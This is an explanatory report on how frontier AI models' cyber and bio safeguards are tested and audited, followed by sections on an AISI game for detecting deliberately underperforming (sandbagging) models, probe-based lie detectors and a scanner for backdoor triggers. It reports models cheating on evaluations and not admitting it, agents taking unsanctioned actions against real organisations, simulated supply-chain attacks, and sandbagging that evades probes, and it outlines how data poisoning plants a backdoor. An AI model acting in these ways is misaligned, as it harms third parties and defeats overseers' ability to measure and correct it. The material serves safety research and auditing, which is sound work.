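Vetted users may skip some of these checks. Anthropic verifies life scientists through one programme and planned to admit security professionals through another. At launch, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Vetting can fail even when the software works, for example if an approved customer loses control of an account. Anthropic also gives every Claude Enterprise customer narrower access to Mythos 5.1, the stronger model, through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review.

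The rules for what to block are based partly on who is likely to be asking. Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but it blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code. Some honest researchers also study compiled programs, so the rule blocks some legitimate work. OpenAI likewise expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

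Anthropic's outside testers found Fable 5.1's safeguards hard to break. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 risky questions and obtained useful information on two. These are good results, though a state agency could spend far longer than 74 hours on an attack.

Repeated attempts can succeed despite Astra's 91.5 per cent refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 per cent. A classifier that stopped 98 per cent of the attempts that got past the model would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent. But a request that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the classifier too, so multiplying the failure rates can overstate the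 layers' combined protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a stricter test, in which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A test of Fable 5.1's hacking ability through the public interface would mostly measure Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Anthropic's classifiers fire. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the two models scored almost the same. Anthropic therefore publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. It reports what Mythos 5.1 can do with all safeguards off, because that shows the ability of the underlying model.

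Refusals can also distort a score less visibly. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI uses the experts' score of 80 per cent as a warning level. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, or 38 correct answers, but it had declined many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent, or 54 answers. Astra would have needed only ten of the 16 additional answers to reach the experts' level.

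OpenAI treats the adjusted score as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, instead excludes refused questions, which gives a fair estimate only if the model would do about as well on them as on the rest. Testers can avoid both assumptions by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. However, this version can score lower than the ordinary model. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, a helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, while ordinary Astra scored 0.40. The gap may be noise, or the different training may have made the helpful-only version less capable.

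"Safeguards off" can therefore mean that the tester disabled the classifiers, used a version that never learned to refuse, or both. It can also describe a test that left more safeguards in place than either of these. The cyber results OpenAI published just before Astra's release reflected what a customer with Daybreak Blue access could do, so they do not necessarily show what someone with the bare weights could do.

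### What the developers and their contractors measured

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit. Anthropic gave it ten attempts at each flaw. In half of the attempts, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Mythos 5.1 ran code of its own choosing in 222 of the 410 attempts, or 54 per cent. In a separate test on an old version of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox, it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts.

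Another test gave models fully patched open-source software with no hint of where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 achieved the highest grade, control over what the program does next, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and four for the general-purpose Claude Opus 5. All three models found at least a memory-related crash in about 80 per cent of trials. The restricted model's advantage was in turning flaws into attacks, which gives some support to Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code while blocking exploits.

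OpenAI reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, but this cannot be compared with Anthropic's 54 per cent. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded in only one of its five attempts at each flaw would score 100 per cent by that method, but 20 per cent if the score were the share of attempts that succeeded.

Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

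The most direct evidence for the Critical rating comes from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because some systems might still lack patches, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the tests.

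Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive skills, gave Astra 226 tasks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. Published successes against hardened targets are few, so whether Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold is a matter of judgement. Choosing the stricter rating was reasonable, because tests can miss abilities and that rating triggers stronger protections.

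Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but wrote that the model is getting closer to the upper one. The upper tier requires fully autonomous operations with new kinds of attack, which Anthropic says it has not yet seen. Astra's "Critical" label does not establish that it is far more dangerous than a "Tier 1" model, because the two companies use different definitions and have not published a like-for-like test. An auditor should compare results on the same tasks with the same budget.

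### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI tests a model's ability and its safeguards separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. AISI assessed OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in a separate exercise. AISI later tested Astra on the harder Zero Energy network with cyber safeguards off, and that test is so far the strongest outside evidence of the model's ability.

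A recorded success may come from cheating, however. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the analysis of written reasoning because it lacked full access to theirs. Before publishing results, AISI staff read transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated them.

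Testing without safeguards also puts outsiders at risk. An evaluation on 28 July 2026 led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and reports that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI used. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had removed the classifiers and left the agents connected to the internet. He is right that the combination was risky, but evaluators can keep safeguards off and still confine a model to a simulation.

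In September AISI announced that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), published by The Next Web, Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

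OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took the chance in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Both results can be true because the tests measured behaviour in different situations, and an auditor who saw only one could have reached the wrong conclusion about which model was safer. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* makes the sensible point that good behaviour in OpenAI's tests does not establish that Astra will respect limits everywhere.

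### Worst-case fine-tuning for open-weight models

Classifiers and vetting protect Astra because OpenAI runs it on its own computers, but they don't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing such a model as released would show what a careless user could do with it, but the developer also needs to know what a determined user could do. To try to find out, the developer's own experts can retrain the model for harmful tasks in a secure setting before release, a method called *worst-case fine-tuning*.

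In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

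The method is much more informative than asking the released model harmful questions, since it directly tests the retraining an attacker would try. But it measures only what one team achieved with its techniques and budget. Attackers can keep working on published weights for years, using tools that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. The developer cannot recall the weights if those tests underestimated what attackers could achieve.

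It is reasonable to compare a release with the open models people can already download and ask how much danger it adds. But if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow considerably even though each release passes this test. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would prevent this, but it might also lead a developer to withhold a model that would add almost no danger.

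The gap between open and closed models has narrowed since the gpt-oss study. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match Astra's cyber ability between January and April 2027. This rough extrapolation suggests that OpenAI's restrictions may give defenders months rather than years.

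Developers have also tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to recover by retraining. In October, AISI tested this on open-weight biological models and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Developers that rely on filtering therefore still need to test what retraining can restore.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

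*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor independently checks more of the company's claims and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

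Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as current best practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced models. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. They do not think the third and fourth levels are technically or organisationally feasible yet. Today's audits therefore cannot prove that a developer has no hidden version of a model, although they can make one harder to conceal.

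An auditor of a model like Astra would first need a list of every version, including helpful-only ones, and of who can use each. The next step would be to test the least restricted version with full access to its reasoning and enough computing time, because AISI has shown that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. To judge the safeguards, the auditor would also need the classifiers' settings and records of what they blocked and missed. Brundage and colleagues would add training records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff, which could reveal a model missing from the official list.

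These findings can go out of date quickly. If Anthropic loosened a classifier the day after an audit, users could access more of Fable 5.1's offensive ability even though its weights had not changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the conditions on which it depends and expire when those conditions no longer hold. Automated monitoring could detect a changed setting, while a new model or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review.

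### Models used only inside a company

An auditor who examines only released models will miss the period when a developer's own staff use a stronger one. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Their definition includes internal versions that have weaker safeguards than the public model, so it would cover a helpful-only Astra.

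Such a report would examine means, motive and opportunity, both for a model that misbehaves on its own and for an employee who misuses it. A dishonest employee's means include how much more the internal model helps with an attack than public models do. Evidence about motive could come from security vetting and records of past violations, and evidence about opportunity from how many people have each level of access and how their work is monitored. The comparison with public models is especially useful to an auditor because it directly measures how much ability the company is holding back.

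California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly identical duties when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan, so a developer can comply with a weak one. The European Union's code of practice calls for more detail about how companies use and secure their models, but applies only to companies that sign it. Delaney and colleagues offer their template partly to fill these gaps.

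### Who may look in practice

Governments do much of the outside testing, by agreement with the companies. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. The United States also has a voluntary testing programme, in which the National Security Agency plays a key role. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part. The NSA has the skills to test hacking models, but it is not a disinterested auditor, since it also reportedly uses Mythos in offensive operations.

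In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These embedded evaluators could examine models before release and see how staff use them, which a visiting team with one week cannot easily do. Neither promise is legally binding. The value of both will depend on which models the evaluators may test without safeguards, and whether the evaluators can publish criticism without the company's approval.

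In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks its promise could face political pressure or embarrassment, but an auditor could not use the accord to obtain a court order for access.

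Illinois has an audit law, and a company cannot withdraw from a legal duty as easily as from a promise. But even a compulsory audit could miss a reserve capability if the auditor only checked that the company had followed its own written policies. The results would be much more informative if the auditor could also test unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

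Developers have good reasons to keep some information from auditors. Details of a classifier could help someone evade it, and a helpful-only model would be valuable to a thief. Publishing a company's precautions against dishonest employees could show those employees where the weaknesses are. AISI's incident in July also showed that outside testers can cause harm.

Auditors reply that companies already share sensitive information under controlled conditions with financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could visit the company to examine the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools might summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over. The full report could go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, with a redacted version for the public. Delaney and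 colleagues similarly recommend a confidential annex for information about insider threats.

These arrangements answer most of the security objection, which is strongest against copying weights or publishing the details of safeguards and much weaker against telling an auditor which models exist or allowing supervised tests on the company's own computers. Small audit firms may still lack the security to handle sensitive material, and a company that pays its auditor may expect a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

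The public also has to trust the auditor when an audit is confidential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. Part of METR's confidence relied on a source it could not disclose, so readers cannot fully check its reasoning. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body with the power to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. This body could review evidence like METR's without publishing it.

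## The UK AI Security Institute's test of models that hide their ability

Switching off a model's safeguards does not help an auditor if the model then scores below its real ability. In 2025 AISI ran an auditing game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to test whether experienced researchers could spot this. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed an ability, and a second team tried to identify those. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports that the auditors classified one model correctly at first, and two once they could retrain the models.

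### How the game worked

A red team of three or four people prepared the models and named them after trees. Cedar was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on most of the tasks, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. Baobab, Maple and Yew were harmless, but the red team gave each an odd trait. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple occasionally switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small public model, Llama 3.1 8B, padded with 300 layers that did nothing, so it had the size of a large model and the ability of a small one. Oak had the same odd habits as Baobab, so the auditors could not use those habits to identify the harmless models.

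The blue team, also three or four people, acted as auditors. They received the models' weights and the models' results on everyday reasoning, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking puzzles, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. For comparison, they had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be harmless. The rules barred them from comparing the suspect models with one another or working out which public model each came from, because an outside auditor usually has only one model to examine and no related models to compare it with.

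In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a task. Nobody told them their first-phase results before the second phase began.

The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to put both sandbagging models at 90 per cent or more and all three harmless ones at 50 per cent or less. They also had to back every accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The test was harder than an earlier game run by Anthropic researchers, in which teams had no harmless models to accuse by mistake. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams in that game found a model's hidden objective.

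### How a password proves that an ability exists

Since a low score can also mean that a model lacks an ability, the red team needed test models whose hidden ability they could prove. They used *password-locking*, which makes a model do badly on a task unless a particular password appears in its input. If the model does much better with the password, it must have had the ability all along, provided the password gives no help with the task. The rules of the game also required this.

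They also required a repeatable gain of at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions by *McNemar's test*, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once with the password and once without. It gets 18 questions right only with the password and 4 right only without it. Its result on each of the other 78 is the same both times. The gain is 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points, more than the required 10.

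McNemar's test uses only the 22 questions on which the results differ. If the password had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance that 22 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 4, in either direction, is about 0.4 per cent. This is well below the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the gain counts as significant. A common approximation gives the same verdict:

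(18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 ≈ 8.9,

where any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The size of the gain does not by itself show whether the gain was due to luck. If the model got 30 questions right only with the password and 20 right only without it, the gain would be 10 points, but luck would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. A split of 11 to 1 also gives a gain of 10 points, but luck would produce a split that uneven less than 1 per cent of the time.

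Cedar's password raised its score from 31 to 58 per cent on the hacking puzzles and from 75 to 90 per cent on everyday reasoning. Oak's password raised its score on the puzzles from 28 to 41 per cent. The public model that Oak came from scored 56 per cent, so the red team's training had also removed some ability that the password did not restore.

The blue team had no passwords, and a real auditor wouldn't either, unless a tool like Microsoft's scanner for planted triggers could reconstruct them. No password can prove that a model is hiding nothing. If a harmless model's score fell after the red team trained it, the training might have removed the ability or accidentally locked it. The rules therefore required harmless models to stay within five points of their original scores on every task in the game. Baobab and Maple had lost about ten points on the hacking puzzles, so the red team did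 not ask for verdicts on those puzzles.

### The verdicts

The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

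After the first phase, the blue team wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was "the only model that should be deployed". Their one correct verdict, that Oak was sandbagging, was partly luck. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 75 per cent on the hacking puzzles and 92 per cent on everyday reasoning, where it was not. In the second phase they correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as harmless, but they wrongly cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated some of these probabilities, because the rules gave no reward for a probability below 90 per cent on a sandbagging model.

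Five verdicts are too few to measure how often auditors fail. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct verdicts 19 per cent of the time, and two or fewer half the time. An auditor who cleared every model without testing it would have got three right but caught none of the models that were hiding their ability. The game is more informative about how each method went wrong.

### Reading transcripts

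A transcript records everything a model writes and does during a task. The blue team read some transcripts by hand and searched the rest with AI tools, looking for mistakes that an honest model would be unlikely to make.

Behavioural checks had worked in a practice game, in which the red team made only a token effort to fool the auditors, known as the blue team. One practice model rounded numbers to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and left the last row out of tables. The blue team correctly judged it 91 per cent likely to be hiding its ability. In the main game, the checks failed on a model called Cedar, because neither its transcripts nor its responses to unusual prompts showed that it was doing the same.

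The harmless models, meanwhile, drew suspicion. One AI tool flagged Baobab partly because it had scored 49.9 per cent on the science questions, which the tool took for an attempt to seem average. The blue team grew suspicious of Yew when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. They expected more from a model of its size, although Yew was in effect the same model as the harmless one they were using for comparison.

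The search did find something the red team had missed. In one of 3,200 games of tic-tac-toe, Maple played a character called "Stein", who threatened to break out of a virtual dungeon and hunt down his captor. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Maple may not deserve the label "harmless", although the episode had nothing to do with sandbagging.

Researchers have since looked for behavioural signs that do not depend on spotting a strange mistake. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, when told to sandbag, tended to choose answers by their position in the list. An auditor could shuffle the options and check whether the model's choices stay in the same positions. But because this model was following an instruction, it was more like the practice models than like Cedar. According to the paper,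 a capable enough model could also imitate a normal pattern of answers.

### Trying different prompts

If a model fails on purpose under the usual instructions, different instructions might restore its performance. The blue team tried 16 additions to the prompt, including encouragement, the personas of famous scientists, a psalm, and orders to do badly. They considered a gain from irrelevant text, such as the psalm, especially suspicious because it should not improve the programming of a model that isn't underperforming on purpose.

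Most of the first-phase verdicts came from these experiments, and most were wrong. Cedar improved less than Yew and the comparison model did. Some harmless models did better when the prompt included text that seemed irrelevant. Each model responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

The number of experiments made flukes likely. The blue team had to judge 21 combinations of model and task, with 16 prompts for each, which made 336 comparisons. At the 5 per cent significance level, about 17 of these would appear to show an effect even if no prompt had any. The team did not have time to repeat enough of them to identify the flukes.

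Maple succeeded in only 5 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, but in 48 per cent after the blue team included a winning game in Maple's prompt. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so any model could win by copying the example, but the blue team took the improvement as strong evidence of sandbagging.

Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points, which was a genuine clue. After the game, the researchers found that prompting was more informative when they compared each suspect with the public model it came from, because the sandbagging models generally gained more than their originals. But an outside auditor will seldom have an earlier version for this comparison that is equally capable and known to be harmless.

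### Probes on internal activations

Like the detector that flags hacking requests to Fable 5.1, the blue team's *probes* read a model's activations. To build one, the team showed a model true and false statements, together with an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest person. They recorded the activations at one layer and gave each activation a weight, choosing the weights that best separated the honest cases from the dishonest ones. The probe multiplies new activations by these weights and adds up the results to get a score, *z*. It then converts the score into a probability of dishonesty:

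1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*).

In a layer with just two activations, the probe might give them weights of 2 and −1. If the activations are 2 and 1, *z* = 4 − 1 = 3 and the probability is 95 per cent. If they are 0.5 and 1, *z* = 0 and the probability is 50 per cent. Layers in real models have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. The blue team averaged the scores over each answer and compared them with scores from ordinary conversations. They hoped that a pattern learned from simple lies would also appear when a model got a question wrong on purpose.

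Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent increase. Later checks with the password confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar stopped sandbagging. The blue team would have done better in the first phase if they had trusted the probes, but they had reasons for doubt. Baobab's double negatives repeatedly set off its probe, and the team could see this but couldn't correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set.

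The probes failed completely on Oak. The blue team caught this by telling each model to sandbag and checking whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so they ignored it. Taylor and Bloom, who both worked on the game, write in an informal commentary that they still do not know why the probes failed on Oak.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It tested lie detectors on 13 models that AISI had trained to hide something and deny it when asked. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.50. Two kinds of probe and a detector based on word probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were merely told to lie, but they scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. An AI judge that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82,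 partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the study whose method the blue team had followed. Its probes had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones, but the first figure fell to 73 per cent after correction.

Newer probes still do not reliably detect sandbagging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports results for eight models with hidden goals, measured by how often a probe scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The typical figure was about 90 per cent. The probes did worst, at 60 to 64 per cent, on a model that sandbagged in mathematics, the one most like the models in AISI's game. However, they examined the models' answers when asked if they had been truthful, which is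 a different task from detecting a deliberate mistake during a test.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team looked for a question that the suspect model consistently got wrong and a stronger model got right. They trained the suspect model on the stronger model's answer, repeating that single example up to 64 times. Then they tested the suspect model on the whole task again and kept the version that did best.

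The results below include some that the researchers obtained after the game.

| Model and task | Sandbagging? | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, everyday reasoning | Yes | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking puzzles | Yes | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak, hacking puzzles | Yes | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab, science | No | 55% | 65% | – |
| Yew, science | No | 26% | 35% | – |
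| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | No | 28% | 98% | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | No | 5% | 59% | – |

Training on one demonstration brought the sandbagging models at least to the level they reached with the password in every case. One example can't teach a model to solve dozens of unrelated hacking puzzles, but Cedar and Oak already had most of the skill, so the training only had to change when they used it.

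But harmless models can also have unused ability. They may misread the instructions, format an answer wrongly or call a tool incorrectly, and a good example can correct these habits. The gain shows that a model was underperforming, but not why. It can also come from copying, as in tic-tac-toe, where the two harmless models in the table gained more than Cedar. Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain may not show how much ability it was hiding. Oak gained 36 points from training but only 13 from its password.

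The blue team saw Cedar's large gains and correctly accused it of hiding its ability. They also saw Baobab gain 10 points in science, and kept their wrong verdict on it. They ran out of time before training any model on the hacking puzzles, so they never saw Oak's gain, and they did not train Yew at all. A rule that flagged any gain above 15 points, excluding tic-tac-toe, would have classified all five models correctly. But an auditor would have to choose that threshold without knowing which models were hiding their ability, and a different set of harmless models might need a different one.

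Training on one task and testing on another was less reliable. Training Cedar on one science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training Oak on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not raise its score on the hacking puzzles, where it was sandbagging. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which raised no scores and lowered many. This kind of training had sometimes recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies of password-locked models, but those studies had generally used training material closer to the test.

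Earlier work had found that adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights could improve its performance. The researchers tried this after the game. The best noise level raised scores by an average of about 9 per cent on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4 per cent where it was not, which is too small a difference to rely on.

It may also be possible to restore an ability without training. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found a direction in a model's activations by taking the difference between their averages when it was sandbagging and when it was answering honestly. While the model was sandbagging, they changed only its position along that direction, at one layer, to the honest value. They then measured how much of the gap between the sandbagging and honest scores this closed. For example, a model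 that scored 90 per cent when honest, 30 per cent when sandbagging and 75 per cent after the edit would have recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or three-quarters.

The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on small models, and the median recovery was 96 per cent. It failed at every layer on a more robust type of lock. A second method worked on that type too, but it needed internal data recorded while the model read a password.

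These results support AISI's finding that a hidden ability can be easy to restore. They are less useful to an auditor, because the first edit requires examples of the same model answering honestly, which the auditor lacks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar success with a related edit and lists the lack of honest examples as an open problem.

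### Removing concealment and detecting it

An auditor measuring how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. They can train every model on a correct demonstration before the test and use the higher score. If a model that wasn't sandbagging also improves, that would be a false positive in a search for sandbagging, but the auditor still learns more about what someone could get the model to do.

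An accusation of sandbagging needs stronger evidence. Suppose 50 models out of 1,000 are sandbagging, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. It would flag 45 sandbagging models and 190 others, so about four accusations in five would be wrong, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training in dangerous-capability tests now, while research on detection continues. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. An auditor who only restores the model's score could miss this warning sign.

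Removal needs a correct demonstration, and open-ended work such as research may have no agreed correct answer to demonstrate. A tester interested in new kinds of cyberattack could train a model on old ones, but Oak's results suggest that this might not work if the model was hiding only the newer skill. Researchers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, but a model that never succeeds would give them nothing to reward. A model might also perform well whenever it detects that it is in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

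The institute notes that outside testers do not always get permission to train a model. The methods that needed only a model's outputs are the easiest to get permission for, but they failed most clearly.

### How far the results carry over

Cedar and Oak both came from the same public model, Llama 3.3 70B, so models from another family might behave differently. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and sandbagging could be harder to spot in work where experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

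The largest uncertainty arises because the red team deliberately made the models hide their ability. This imitates fairly well a developer who trains a model to cheat on an audit, but it is less clear how far the results apply to a model that begins to sandbag without anyone intending it. Such a model might have to work out when and how to underperform, which Cedar and Oak did not, and its written reasoning could then reveal the sandbagging. But it might also resist the kind of training that easily unlocked Cedar's hidden ability. Taylor and Bloom think the artificial set-up could have favoured either side.

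Cedar and Oak may not have represented their own behaviour as deliberate. They may have learned to give worse answers in certain conditions, much like a reflex, in which case a probe for deception would have little to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B was unreliable at reporting on its own internal states. These findings weaken the game as evidence against probes, since a probe might do better on a knowingly deceptive model. But the probes also did badly on the models whose hidden beliefs Cooney and colleagues had verified.

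The red team started a sixth model, Willow, that was more likely to represent its sandbagging as deliberate, but did not finish it in time. Taylor and Bloom have invited other researchers to experiment with it.

The game is also hard to repeat. Once the auditors know which models were sandbagging, another round needs new models and hundreds of hours of skilled work. This is one reason researchers have turned to AI investigators, which can examine the same models many times with no memory of the answers.

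## Microsoft's scanner for models with planted triggers

The passwords in AISI's game restored an ability that a model was hiding. A backdoor works in much the same way, except that the trigger releases harmful behaviour. An auditor who could recover the trigger from the model's weights could set off that behaviour in a laboratory and observe it. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that can recover triggers for some backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

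### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data. To make a coding assistant sabotage one company's project, the attacker collects ordinary programming requests, adds the project's name to some of them, and pairs those with answers that contain a security hole. The other requests keep their sound answers, so the model learns to write insecure code when the project's name appears and sound code otherwise.

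In symbols, if *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, the model follows

*p*_target(*y* | *x*) when *x* contains *T*, and

*p*_normal(*y* | *x*) when it does not.

The same weights produce both kinds of behaviour, so there is no separate piece of malicious code for an inspector to find and delete.

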